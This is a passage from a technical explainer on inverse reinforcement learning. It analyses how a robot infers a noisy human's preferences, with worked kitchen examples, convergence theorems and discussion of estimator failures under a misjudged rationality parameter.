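The coverage theorem does not require any demonstrator to be close to optimal. A reward is wrong if d* loses more than δ under it, and at least one demonstrator must rule out each wrong reward. The test compares the wrong reward with a reference reward under which d* is optimal. The demonstrator's loss under the wrong reward is the sum of three parts: the loss of d* under that reward, which is more than δ; the increase in d*'s advantage over her when the wrong reward replaces the reference reward, which must be positive; and her loss under the reference reward, which must be within δ of her tolerance. The sum exceeds her tolerance, so the robot rules out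 the wrong reward. If this holds for every wrong reward, the gap is at most δ, and for any δ above zero a finite number of demonstrators can be enough.

Neither theorem is enough to identify θ*. The degeneracy that Ng and Russell described remains, because a reward that is equal everywhere always stays in the set. To avoid picking it, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most separates the demonstrators' average behaviour from that of a poor baseline policy, such as acting at random.

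### Where fitting a single reward fails

Kim and colleagues also prove that two common estimators can keep a constant error on data that make the closeness bound arbitrarily small. The maximum-entropy estimator models each demonstrator as Boltzmann-like, with β fixed in advance from her tolerance, and searches for the single reward that makes all the data most probable.

The counterexample has one state and two actions, of which the first is better. In one version, a good demonstrator picks the first action 95% of the time and has a tolerance of 0.05. Many bad demonstrators always pick the second and have a tolerance of 1, which rules out no rewards. The good demonstrator alone therefore determines the set of possible rewards, and none of them puts the second action more than 0.053 above the first. The maximum-entropy estimator, however, treats every bad demonstrator as evidence for the second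 action. If β is 5 for the good demonstrator and 1 for the others, twelve bad demonstrators are enough for its estimate to put the second action at least 0.5 above the first. A Boltzmann human picks the worse of two actions at most half the time, so the model can fit people who always pick one action only by giving that action the higher reward.

The ranking estimator learns from comparisons between demonstrations. In its counterexample, one demonstrator always takes the best of three actions, two nearly always take the second action, and one always takes the third. The estimator correctly learns that each of the first three demonstrators does better than the last. But two of these comparisons favor the second action and only one favors the best action, so the estimator puts all the reward on the second. The intersection avoids this error, but it is also given the first demonstrator's tolerance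 of 0, which means that she is perfect.

Kim and colleagues compared the intersection with the maximum-entropy estimator in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where demonstrators headed for a goal but knew only some of the portals. The researchers measured how much the optimal behaviour loses under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 | Loss with 20 |
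|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal more than the last | Intersection | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Intersection | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The lower half of the table is better evidence for the coverage theorem than the upper half. No demonstrator in the lower half knows more than one portal, whereas the twentieth demonstrator in the upper half knows every portal and is therefore optimal.

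The language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on arithmetic problems that require a chain of up to five tool calls. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues checked how often the trained model scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. The model trained with their method did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. The maximum-entropy estimator averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

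This comparison is biased toward the intersection because the baseline policy writes "unknown" for every tool, which is the same mistake the demonstrators make. Subtracting the baseline from the demonstrators' average behaviour cancels the mistakes and leaves the correct calls, so some of the improvement may have little to do with tolerances.

### When the tolerance is too small

All the guarantees assume that no declared ε is too small. If a demonstrator's loss under θ* exceeds her declared ε, the intersection excludes θ*, and no later demonstrator can restore it.

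Suppose the cook errs on 5% of her actions, and a robot computes her average loss over everything it has seen. With a tolerance of 0.1, the robot wrongly excludes soup if she errs more than twice in 20 actions, which has a probability of 8%, or more than ten times in 100, which has a probability of 1%. More data therefore makes this robot less likely to exclude soup wrongly, whereas it makes a robot that allows no errors more likely to do so. With a tolerance of 0.04, more data is harmful again, because in the long run the robot is certain to exclude soup.

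Adding demonstrators shrinks the set, but it also raises the risk that the set excludes θ*, because any one of their tolerances may be too small. If each of 20 tolerances is large enough with probability 0.95, independently of the others, then all 20 are large enough with probability 0.36.

The robot may not notice that something is wrong. The flat reward satisfies any tolerance, so the set of possible rewards never becomes empty. A robot choosing from a short list of dishes could detect the problem by finding that none was left.

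Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the tolerances may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with mild values and lowering them while monitoring validation performance and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints. But validation needs an independent measure of what the person wants, which the robot lacks, and a nearly flat reward barely violates the constraints. Both experiments set every ε to 0.1 regardless of how much the demonstrator knew, so they don't show how a wrong tolerance affects the learned reward.

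A large ε keeps the robot from ruling out θ*, but it also keeps the robot from ruling out wrong rewards, and the coverage theorem requires tolerances close to the actual losses. In the two-dish kitchen, any ε between 0.05 and 0.95 keeps soup and drops salad in the long run. But if the choice were between soup and a stew that shares nine of its ten items, the same cook would lose 0.05 per action if she wanted soup and about 0.14 if she wanted stew, and ε would have to fall between those two numbers.

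## A robot that knows how often the human errs

The robots in the last section failed because they didn't allow enough for the cook's mistakes. Now suppose the robot's model of her is exactly right. The robot knows that she is Boltzmann-rational, knows her β, and includes θ* in its list with a probability above zero. Her mistakes then slow the robot's learning, but its belief in θ* can still approach certainty, provided that her choices keep depending on what she wants.

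### How fast the belief rises

In the two-dish kitchen, the cook picks the right ingredient with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−β)), which adds β to the log-odds of her true dish. Otherwise she subtracts β. The average gain per action is

$$\beta p - \beta(1-p) = \beta \tanh(\beta/2)$$

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The gain is positive for any β above zero, however often she errs. It is also the KL divergence between the choices of a cook who wants soup and those of one who wants salad. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in expected log-likelihood lost, and it is zero only if the two are identical.

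A belief of 0.99 corresponds to log-odds of 4.6. Dividing 4.6 by the average gain in log-odds per action gives roughly the number of actions needed to move the belief from 0.5 to 0.99.

| β | Right choices | Average gain in log-odds | Rough number of actions to 0.99 | Actions until the average belief is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.12 | 38 | about 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 10 | about 26 |
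| 5 | 99% | 4.93 | 1 | 2 |

At β = 0.5, about 14 of the 38 choices are mistakes, yet the robot still becomes nearly certain of the person's preferences. For small β the gain per choice is roughly β²/2, so halving β makes learning about four times slower. By the same arithmetic, the robot needs about 920 choices in the earlier kitchen example, where each choice moved the log-odds by only 0.1.

The last column is larger because a minority of unlucky runs lower the average. After ten actions at β = 1, the belief is above 0.99 in 47% of runs, but the average over all runs is 0.91. A graph of the average therefore makes learning look slower than it is in a typical run.

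### Why the average belief cannot fall

One or more mistakes by the human can lower b(θ*), but if the robot's model of the human is correct, the expected value of b(θ*) never falls. The proof takes three steps.

1. Let Z(a) be the probability the robot gave to action a before seeing it, averaged over everything the human might want. Bayes' rule, turned upside down, is

$$\frac{1}{b'(\theta^*)} = \frac{Z(a)}{P(a \mid \theta^*)\, b(\theta^*)}$$

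2. Average this over the actions she might take. Because the model is right, she takes action a with probability P(a | θ*), which cancels the same term in the denominator:

$$\sum_a P(a \mid \theta^*)\, \frac{Z(a)}{P(a \mid \theta^*)\, b(\theta^*)} = \frac{\sum_a Z(a)}{b(\theta^*)} = \frac{1}{b(\theta^*)}$$

The inverse of the belief is therefore a martingale.

3. Jensen's inequality implies that the average of a positive quantity is at least the inverse of the average of its inverse. The average of 1/b′ is 1/b, so the average of b′ is at least b.

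In the kitchen at β = 1, a belief of 0.5 has an inverse of 2. A tomato changes the inverse to 1.37, with probability 0.731, and spinach changes it to 3.72, with probability 0.269. The average is still 2, while the average belief has risen to 0.61. (If some action has probability zero under θ*, the average inverse can fall, which only strengthens the conclusion.)

The second step uses a result from the mathematician Joseph Doob's paper for the Second Berkeley Symposium. The ratio of one hypothesis's likelihood to another's is a martingale if the hypothesis in the denominator is true. The inverse of the robot's belief in the true preference is 1 plus the sum of the odds of each wrong preference against the true one, and each of those odds is a ratio of this kind.

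Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove the same result directly. None of the many economists and statisticians they asked claimed to know it, although none was surprised. They also prove that the expected logarithm of the belief never falls, a stronger result that the statistician I. J. Good had attributed to Alan Turing. Neither proof requires the observations to be independent or alike. This matters in a kitchen, where the cook's next choice depends on what is on the counter and what the robot has just fetched.

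The average belief in a true hypothesis can rise even when most observations lower that belief. In Francetich and Kreps's example, Alice thinks there is a 0.1 probability that her die is loaded to land on five one time in five. If it is, there is an 80% chance that her next throw isn't a five, which lowers her belief to 0.096. But a five raises it to 0.118, so her belief after the throw averages 0.1006.

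The same mathematics limits how often a run can go badly. If the belief starts at 0.5, it falls below 0.01 in at most 15% of runs, by a bound that Francetich and Kreps derive from the logarithm. The inverse of the belief gives a tighter bound of 2%. The inverse starts at 2 and would have to reach 100, and if it did so in more than 2% of runs, its average at that moment would be above 2, which is impossible. In the two-dish kitchen at β = 1, the true figure is 0.7%.

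These results can be used to test simulations, where the experimenter knows θ*. If the average of b(θ*) over many runs keeps falling, either the human model is wrong or the program isn't applying Bayes' rule correctly. The test needs many runs because, after five actions at β = 1, the average over 10 runs has a standard error of about 0.08, so a dip of that size could easily be chance.

The upper bound in ChefWorld was a plateau rather than a fall, so it passes this test. But Francetich and Kreps show that, under a correct model, the expected belief in the true preference stays level only if that preference predicts the next observation with exactly the same probabilities as the robot's overall forecast. With two dishes, this happens only when the action carries no information, but with three it can also happen by coincidence. If soup makes a tomato 50% likely, and two equally probable wrong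 dishes make it 80% and 20% likely, the next choice doesn't change the belief in soup, but it makes one wrong dish more probable than the other, which ends the coincidence. A truly flat ChefWorld average would therefore mean either that the human's choices had stopped revealing her dish or that the robot's model was wrong.

### When the belief reaches 1

The robot's belief in the person's true preferences always settles at some value, because it is bounded and its expected value never falls. That value could be below 1, such as 0.8.

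The easiest case is when the human faces the same choice repeatedly. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) gives a full proof of a result that Doob had only outlined in 1949. The theorem implies that if θ* is drawn from the prior, and each candidate predicts a different distribution of behaviour, the robot's belief concentrates on θ* with probability 1. The theorem allows exceptions only among preferences whose combined prior probability is zero, so there are none on a finite list where every dish starts with positive probability.

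Real tasks don't repeat one choice forever. For two candidates and independent actions, a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 gives the exact condition. Let θ be the wrong preference, and define the overlap between the two predictions for action t as

$$\rho_t = \sum_a \sqrt{P_t(a \mid \theta^*)\, P_t(a \mid \theta)}$$

The overlap is 1 if both preferences predict the same behaviour and 0 if they have no action in common. With a finite β, every action is possible under both, and then with probability 1

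$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\rho_t) = \infty \;\Rightarrow\; b(\theta^*) \to 1, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\rho_t) < \infty \;\Rightarrow\; 0 < \lim b(\theta^*) < 1$$

*Some applications of martingale theory (II)* (Gubinelli, 2021) gives a short proof. Let L be the likelihood of all the actions so far under the wrong preference, divided by their likelihood under the true one. L is a martingale with an average of 1. The average of its square root is the product of all the overlaps, and the square root divided by that product is another positive martingale, so this ratio converges to a finite value. If the sum in the condition is infinite, the product shrinks to zero, so L does too, and the robot rules out the wrong preference. If the sum is finite, the limit of L still has an average of 1, so L can't go to zero in every run. No finite set of actions affects whether L goes to zero, so it does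 so either in every run or in none. Since the first is impossible, L never goes to zero when the sum is finite.

With a longer list of candidates, b(θ*) tends to 1 exactly when the sum is infinite for each wrong candidate. Li and colleagues required the summed log-likelihood ratios to grow without limit. If the actions are independent, Kakutani's theorem identifies the humans for whom they do. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) connects Doob's theorem to the same idea for independent observations with differing distributions. Convergence depends on whether the complete, infinite record of behaviour under one parameter could also have come from another.

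In the two-dish kitchen, the overlap is 1/cosh(β/2), which is 0.887 at β = 1. Each action therefore adds 0.113 to the sum, so the sum grows without limit and the robot's belief in her true preferences tends to 1. The same happens for any fixed β above zero, even if she errs 49% of the time.

### How the evidence runs out

The sum is finite if the choices become uninformative fast enough. Gubinelli gives the example of comparing a fair coin with a series of coins whose bias shrinks over time. In the kitchen, the stakes can shrink similarly if the robot gradually takes over the cooking, so that a wrong item from her delays dinner less and less. The stake of a choice here is β times the difference in Q between the two ingredients. When the stake is small, the choice adds about one eighth of the stake's square to the sum.

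Suppose the stake of her t-th choice is 1/√t. The sum of the squared stakes is infinite, so the belief tends to 1, but the average log-odds take about 6,000 actions to reach the value that corresponds to a belief of 0.99. If the stake is 1/t instead, the sum of the squares is finite, and the average log-odds never rise above 0.78. If the stake starts at 1 and halves every time, the robot's log-odds can rise by at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is 2, so a belief that starts at 0.5 can't pass about 0.88, even if she makes no mistakes.

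A finished task is a more abrupt version of this. Once dinner is ready, she does the same things whichever dish she wanted, and every later overlap is 1. Only finitely many terms of the sum are above zero, and the belief stays wherever the last informative action left it. (If the robot sees her stop at exactly three tomatoes, of course, this tells it the dish. The difficulty arises when the task ends without such a clear sign, for instance because she is called away.)

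A robot can also stop getting evidence about a person's preferences because it helps her. Suppose that, at β = 1, it takes over the cooking as soon as its belief in either dish passes 0.95, and leaves the cook to lay the table. It reaches this point after about six of her actions on average. It chooses the right dish in 95.3% of runs, where b(θ*) stays at 0.953, and the wrong dish in the other 4.7%, where b(θ*) stays at 0.047. The average of b(θ*) over runs therefore plateaus at 0.91, although the robot's model of her is perfect and it applies Bayes' rule without error. If it waits until its belief in one dish passes 0.99, the plateau rises to 0.987, but she has to make about 11 choices before it starts to help.

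The martingale argument covers this last case, but Kakutani's theorem doesn't, because whether she gets another informative choice depends on her earlier ones. Something similar may have happened in ChefWorld, where the robot picks first on every turn and can supply the ingredient that would have distinguished two dishes if the human had chosen it.

### What a fixed number of actions can teach

Suppose the cook wants soup, has β = 1, and is called away after five choices. The robot's belief in soup then depends only on how many of the five were tomatoes.

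| Tomatoes out of five | Share of runs | Belief in soup |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.9% | 0.993 |
| 4 | 38.4% | 0.953 |
| 3 | 28.3% | 0.731 |
| 2 | 10.4% | 0.269 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.047 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.007 |

The average belief in soup is 0.81. The geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms of the beliefs and then undoing the logarithm, is 0.73. It is lower because confident errors reduce it more than they reduce the average. If a robot that assumes the human never errs rules out θ* in even one run in a thousand, its geometric mean is exactly zero.

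The geometric mean is the more useful of the two because it has an exact limit. Let H be the uncertainty about θ left after the data, measured as entropy:

$$H = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_\theta b(\theta) \ln b(\theta)\Big]$$

The expectation here is over all the data the robot might see. If the prior and the human model are right, then among all the runs that produce the same data, each preference θ is the true one in a share b(θ) of them. The average of ln b(θ*) over those runs is therefore the sum of b(θ) ln b(θ), and averaging over all possible data gives −H. So

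$$\text{geometric mean of } b(\theta^*) = e^{-H}$$

No other updating rule has a higher average log score. If another rule assigns probabilities r given the same data, its average log score is the sum of b(θ) ln r(θ). This falls short of the Bayesian score by the KL divergence of r from b, which is never negative. The result holds on average over the prior, but not for each preference separately. A robot that always reports soup with certainty can't be beaten when the cook wants soup, but it assigns zero probability to her true preference when she wants something else.

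Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, use this limit to compare simulated humans. The uncertainty left is the uncertainty at the start minus the mutual information, which is the amount that the behaviour reveals about the preference:

$$H = H(\theta) - I(\theta; \text{data})$$

The mutual information therefore limits how much any method of inference can improve on the prior, and a human with the right kind of bias can raise it above the level that optimal behaviour provides. In the five-choice kitchen, the uncertainty falls from ln 2 = 0.693 to 0.310, so the five choices reveal 0.383 and the geometric mean is e^(−0.310) = 0.73. A single choice reveals 0.111, and five reveal less than five times that amount because later choices partly repeat what earlier ones have shown.

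Ranking methods by their ordinary average b(θ*), the belief in the true preference, as Li and colleagues did, can reward overconfidence. Suppose a robot does the same inference and then rounds its belief to certainty in whichever dish is ahead. It is right in 87.6% of runs, so its average b(θ*) is 0.876, compared with 0.81 for the robot that doesn't round.

The uncertainty left also limits how often the robot's best guess can be right. The tool for this is Fano's inequality. In the standard form that Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, present, a guess among M equally likely candidates must be wrong with probability

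$$P(\text{error}) \ge 1 - \frac{I + \ln 2}{\ln M}$$

where I is the mutual information between the true candidate and the guess. The guess can't contain more information than the actions it came from, so the information in the actions can stand in for I.

With only two dishes, the right-hand side is never above zero and the formula is useless. A sharper version works. If e is the probability of a wrong guess, then

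$$-e \ln e - (1-e) \ln(1-e) \ge H$$

With H = 0.310, e must be at least 0.093. The robot guesses the dish whose ingredient it has seen more often, and its actual error rate is 0.124. Fano's inequality also limits the average belief. Among runs with the same data, the average of b(θ*) is the sum of the squared beliefs, which can't be larger than the largest belief. The largest belief is the chance that the best guess is right. So after five choices at β = 1, the average belief of a robot that follows Bayes' rule can't be above 0.907, and its actual value is 0.81.

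The standard form becomes useful when the list is longer. Scarlett and Cevher show that if the observations are independent once the true candidate is fixed, their combined information is at most the sum of the information in each. Suppose there are eight equally likely dishes, and every action is a separate choice between two ingredients whose Q values differ by at most 1. At β = 1, each choice provides at most 0.111, so five choices provide at most 0.555, and even the best guess is wrong at least 40% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 10% takes at least 11 choices.

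The main ChefWorld experiment ran for 200 steps. If the human's choices there had been of this kind, they could have carried up to 22 nats of information. Identifying one of eight recipes takes only ln 8 = 2.08 nats, so Fano's inequality would not limit the robot's accuracy. But if a wrong ingredient lowered her reward by 0.1 instead of 1, all 200 choices together would carry at most 0.25 nats. The robot's best guess would then be wrong at least 54% of the time, and even a perfectly informed robot's average belief in the correct recipe would stay below 0.46.

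## A robot that misjudges how often the human errs

So far the robot has known the cook's β. In practice a designer has to pick a value, and Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) that earlier work usually left β at 1 or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. With a wrong value, the robot's belief in the dish the cook prefers still tends to 1 if it only has to learn which of two she prefers. But if it also has to learn how strongly she prefers that dish, its belief can converge on a wrong answer.

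### When only the ranking is in doubt

Let β̂ be the value of β that the robot assumes. In the two-dish kitchen, each choice now moves the log-odds by β̂, but how often the human picks the right ingredient still depends on her real β. At β = 1 she picks it 73.1% of the time, so the log-odds of the true dish rise by 0.462β̂ per action on average, which is positive for any β̂ above zero.

| Assumed β̂ (true β = 1) | Belief in soup after one slip, from 0.5 | Rough number of actions to 0.99 | Runs at least 99% sure of the wrong dish after five choices |
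|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 100 | none |
| 1 | 0.269 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 2 | 12.4% |

The robot that assumes β = 5 is the fastest on average, but it is also the most often badly wrong. Its false certainty doesn't last, because tomatoes eventually take a permanent lead, and by 50 choices hardly any runs still favour salad. The robot that assumes β = 0.1 is almost never confidently wrong, but it needs ten times as many actions as the robot with the right β.

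The guarantee that the average of b(θ*) never falls does not hold when β̂ is wrong. Suppose the robot that assumes β̂ = 5 has seen the human pick one tomato and assigns probability 0.993 to soup. Another tomato would raise this belief to nearly 1, and spinach would lower it to 0.5. She picks spinach 26.9% of the time, so the average belief after her next choice falls to 0.87.

### When the strength of a preference is in doubt

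Now suppose the robot knows that she wants soup, but not how much she minds waiting. She loses 1 point each turn, but the robot knows only that the loss is either 1 or 0.2. The gap in Q between tomato and spinach equals this loss.

Only β times this gap affects the cook's behavior, so no number of observations can distinguish a cook with β = 1 and a gap of 1 from one with β = 5 and a gap of 0.2. A robot that assumes β = 5 when watching the first cook expects her to slip about once in 150 turns if each slip loses her a full point, and on 27% of turns if each loses her 0.2 points. She slips on 27% of turns, so the robot settles on a gap of 0.2. With every action, the odds of the true gap of 1 against a gap of 0.2 shrink by a factor of about 2.2 on average.

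This is a case of a theorem that the statistician Robert Berk published in 1966. It says what a Bayesian learner ends up believing when its model is wrong. Let P(a) be how often the human really takes action a, and let P̂(a | θ) be the robot's prediction for a human who wants θ. The KL divergence between the two is

$$D(\theta) = \sum_a P(a)\, \log \frac{P(a)}{\hat{P}(a \mid \theta)}$$

If the observations are independent and of the same kind, then under some technical conditions the belief concentrates on the candidates with the smallest D. For a short list of candidates and one repeated choice, this follows from the law of large numbers. After n actions, the log-odds of θ* against θ are roughly n(D(θ) − D(θ*)). If the robot's model is right, D(θ*) is zero, and no candidate can have a smaller D. In the example, D is zero for a gap of 0.2 and 0.77 for the true gap, which gives the factor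 of e^0.77, or about 2.2.

Whether the mistake matters depends on what the robot does next. Suppose it could buy ready-chopped tomatoes, which would save her a turn but carry a penalty of half a point. She would want them, but a robot that values a turn at 0.2 points won't buy them. If it had also learned the penalty for shopping from her noisy choices, it would have underestimated that penalty by the same factor of five and made the right decision.

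### When misleading actions win outright

In the simple two-dish kitchen, the robot settles on the wrong dish only if the cook errs more than half the time. Far fewer errors are enough if the candidate preferences differ in both which dish the cook prefers and how strongly.

Suppose the robot's list has two entries: a cook who wants soup and loses 1 point for each wrong pick, and a cook who wants salad and loses only 0.2 points. The real cook matches the first entry. She has β = 1, so she picks tomatoes 73% of the time, but the robot again assumes β̂ = 5. It therefore expects tomatoes 99.3% of the time from a cook who wants soup and 26.9% of the time from one who wants salad. D is 0.77 for soup and 0.46 for salad. Soup has the larger D because the robot expects a soup cook to pick something else only 0.7% of the time, and the real cook does so 27% of the time. Over many turns, the robot becomes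 certain that she wants salad, even though she picks mostly tomatoes.

With these two candidates and β̂ = 5, the robot ends up favouring the wrong one whenever the cook errs on more than about 22% of her turns. If her β is 1, this happens when the robot assumes a β above about 3.1. In a repeated choice between two ingredients, underestimating β can't lead the robot to the wrong preference. Under the true preference, it then predicts a rate of right choices between 50% and her actual rate, which is closer to her behaviour than any prediction below 50%.

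If she erred at exactly the critical rate, the two candidates would fit her actions equally well on average, and the log-odds would have no trend. In each run the belief would keep swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, while its average over many runs would settle at 0.5. An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but if her error rate were close to the critical rate, the belief would behave in much the same way over a few hundred steps.

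The robot does better if its list of candidates also includes a cook who wants soup and loses 0.2 points per turn. That candidate fits the real cook's behaviour perfectly, so the robot settles on it. It then has the right dish and is wrong only about how much she cares. But b(θ*), the probability of the complete true preference, still goes to zero.

### Estimates that survive a wrong β

This shrinking of the reward explains an older, reassuring result. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives an order each round and a robot that may take a different action if it thinks she would prefer it. The reward is a weighted sum of an action's features, and the robot has to learn the weights.

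One robot uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights that make her orders most probable, with no prior. The likelihood depends only on β̂ times the weights, so a wrong β̂ only multiplies the estimate by β/β̂. Multiplying the weights by a positive number doesn't change which action is best, so the robot acts exactly as it would with the right β.

The other robot acts on the average of its belief, which is the best policy if its model is right. Milli and colleagues show that a wrong β̂ can change what this robot does, because β̂ sets how much weight it gives the human's orders relative to its prior. In the kitchen, suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.1 that the human wants soup and sees the human choose one tomato. At β̂ = 1 its belief rises to 0.23 and it fetches spinach, while at β̂ = 5 its belief rises to 0.94 and it fetches a tomato. A maximum-likelihood robot fetches a tomato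 in both cases.

They suggest that this may explain why maximum-entropy methods, which in their setting are maximum likelihood with β fixed at 1, work well in practice. But the proof requires every multiple of the true weights to be available as an estimate. The list with soup at 1 point and salad at 0.2 has no such multiple, and maximum likelihood picks salad there too. The result also concerns the robot's actions rather than its belief, and a robot that keeps only its best estimate has no b(θ*).

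A more recent paper is less forgiving. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also find that a wrong β̂ amounts to a reward multiplied by β/β̂. Their learned policy, however, does not simply take the best action. It chooses with the same kind of noise that the robot assumes in the human, so if the learned reward is too small, the policy is too random. They bound the resulting loss by a constant times

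$$\left(\frac{\beta}{\hat{\beta}} - 1\right)^2$$

and add that "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias." The two papers agree about the estimate and differ about what the robot does with it.

The proof covers only small mismatches. With the constants from the paper's experiments and a fully identifiable reward of the largest allowed size, the ratio β/β̂ could differ from 1 by only about five parts in a million. The formula shows how the loss grows near the right value, but it doesn't apply to a robot whose estimate of β is off by a factor of five.

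### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

Ghosal and colleagues measured how much a wrong β harms the robot's learning. Their simulated humans gave three kinds of feedback on a 10 × 10 grid of coloured tiles. They steered through the grid themselves (demonstrations), chose the better of two routes (comparisons) or stopped a moving robot (e-stops). The reward depended on the colours, and the robot kept a belief over 1,000 candidate rewards.

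To estimate β, the researchers first gave the human four known rewards to pursue, one at a time, and collected five pieces of feedback for each. Only the noise in her feedback was then unknown, so the robot chose the β that made her feedback most probable. The robot then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward and acted on its average belief. The researchers compared robots using the fitted β, a default of 1, and the true value. They scored each robot by its regret, where 0 is as good as knowing the reward and 1 is as bad as acting at random.

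The fitted β was off by about 0.05 on average, and the robot that used it did about as well as the one given the true β. The robot that used the default β did much worse than these two when the human was noisier than the default assumed, but about as well when she was less noisy. The paper's advice is therefore to use a low estimate if β is uncertain.

The candidate rewards all have the same overall size, so the robot can't compensate for a wrong β̂ by shrinking the reward, as the maximum-likelihood robot can. The robot can also have low regret without a high b(θ*). At β̂ = 0.1, one tomato raises its belief in soup only from 0.5 to 0.525, but it fetches the same ingredient as it would if that belief were 0.99.

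Two of the paper's three short arguments for why overestimates do more harm need qualifying. The first is that if the human never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β̂ is. The proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim fails for the strength of a preference. If a cook loses 0.2 points per turn and never slips, a loss of a full point fits the cook's choices better than the true loss does, at any β̂. The argument does hold for the ranking in a choice between two options, because the true reward then has a higher likelihood than any candidate that ranks them the other way.

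When the human errs, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β̂ rises, but the robot's belief depends on how that likelihood compares with the likelihoods of other rewards. The probability that the cook opens the tin of tomatoes is 0.31 under soup at β̂ = 1 and only 0.075 at β̂ = 5. The action's probability under salad falls much further, so the robot's belief in soup is 0.993 at β̂ = 5, compared with 0.69 at β̂ = 1. Overestimating β therefore strengthens the evidence from an error, whether it points towards the true reward or away from it.

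(The remaining argument, that a higher β̂ makes the robot more confident, matches the table of the two-dish kitchen.)

β also determines which kind of feedback is worth asking for. One would expect demonstrations to be the most informative, because the person chooses among all possible actions. Ghosal and colleagues found this only for fairly rational humans. A very noisy demonstrator often takes one of the many actions that reveal little, while a comparison can confine her to two options that differ in a useful way. In one simulation the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed 1 for both undervalued comparisons, and much of its loss came from asking the wrong questions.

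In a small study with real people, seven participants each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by advancing the grid six steps a second and having the marker keep sliding if the person pressed nothing. Comparisons had no time limit. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. Fitting improved on the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the robot chose what to ask (p = 0.0001), but not detectably for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered nearly perfectly. The 35 trials aren't independent because they came from seven people, so the low p-values may overstate the evidence.

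Fitting β also helped when the simulated human's errors came from two systematic biases rather than chance. It cut regret from 0.37 to 0.11, while a robot that knew the biases reduced it to 0.05.

### Learning β together with the preference

Calibration needs a person who will pursue a reward on request, and she may be more careful with her own dinner than with an assigned task. Ghosal and colleagues mention the alternative in a sentence but don't test it. The robot can treat β as one more unknown and keep a joint belief:

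$$b'(\theta, \beta) \propto P(a \mid s, \theta, \beta)\, b(\theta, \beta), \qquad b(\theta) = \sum_{\beta} b(\theta, \beta)$$

Suppose the robot in the two-dish kitchen gives equal probability to β = 1 and β = 5. The cook wants soup but picks three bunches of spinach and two tomatoes. A robot fixed at β̂ = 5 now gives soup a probability of only 0.007. A cook with β = 5 would rarely choose so inconsistently, whichever dish she wanted, so the robot that learns β lowers its probability of β = 5 from 0.5 to 0.001. It therefore gives all five choices less weight, and its probability for soup is 0.269, the same as if it had known that β = 1 from the start.

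This protection is weak until she contradicts herself. Until then, repeated mistakes look like competent choices, and the learning robot becomes more confident in the wrong preference than a robot that knows β = 1. After a single bunch of spinach, the learning robot's belief in soup is 0.14, compared with 0.27 for the robot that knows β. After five in a row, which happens in about one run in 700, it is 0.001 compared with 0.007.

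Learning β also corrects the robot that had wrongly concluded the cook wants salad. If the robot includes β = 1 among the values it considers, the behaviour exactly matches that of a noisy cook who wants soup and loses a full point per turn, and doesn't exactly match that of any cook who wants salad. The robot's belief that the cook wants soup then tends to 1.

Learning β along with her preferences only partly solves the problem of strength. Suppose again that she wants soup, that the penalty for each turn is 1 point or 0.2, and that β is 1 or 5, with all four combinations equally likely at first. The robot soon rules out two of them. The other two, a penalty of 1 with β = 1 and a penalty of 0.2 with β = 5, predict the same choices, so their relative odds never change. The robot's belief in the true penalty settles at 0.5 in every run. This is better than the zero it reaches when the robot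 fixes β̂ at 5, but watching more of the same choices won't raise it. The robot would need evidence about her β from elsewhere, such as a calibration task or a choice whose stakes it already knows.

*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) describes a robot that estimates a simulated human's rationality while the two steer the same system. Rationality here is a depth of reasoning, with five levels, rather than a β. At the lowest level, the human plans as if the robot did nothing, and at each higher level she plans for a robot that expects her to reason at the level below. The robot predicts how the system would move under each level, compares the predictions with what happens, and gives more probability to the levels that fit.

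Ascencio Trejo and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the true mix of levels and the robot's estimate of it for three simulated humans. On a standard test system, the divergence fell from 0.43–0.47 to 0.002–0.042 in eight seconds. These figures are hard to check because the probabilities they publish for this system add up to only 0.90–0.94 instead of 1. On a two-jointed robot arm, the divergence fell from 0.41–0.95 to 0.16–0.48 in a minute, so the estimate was still rough.

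On the test system, planning for the whole estimated mix cut the robot's running cost by 40.1% compared with responding to the most likely level alone, and by 27.5% compared with averaging the stored responses. The simulated human worked 4% harder than in the first alternative and 8% harder than in the second. Her behaviour always came from the five policies on the robot's list, which is the easiest case for the estimator.

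The robot also knew the goal throughout, as in the calibration by Ghosal and colleagues, so these speeds are for learning how a person errs when the robot already knows what she wants. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues expect that an unknown goal would take more computation and might require retraining the candidate policies.

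## Short-sighted humans modelled as merely noisy

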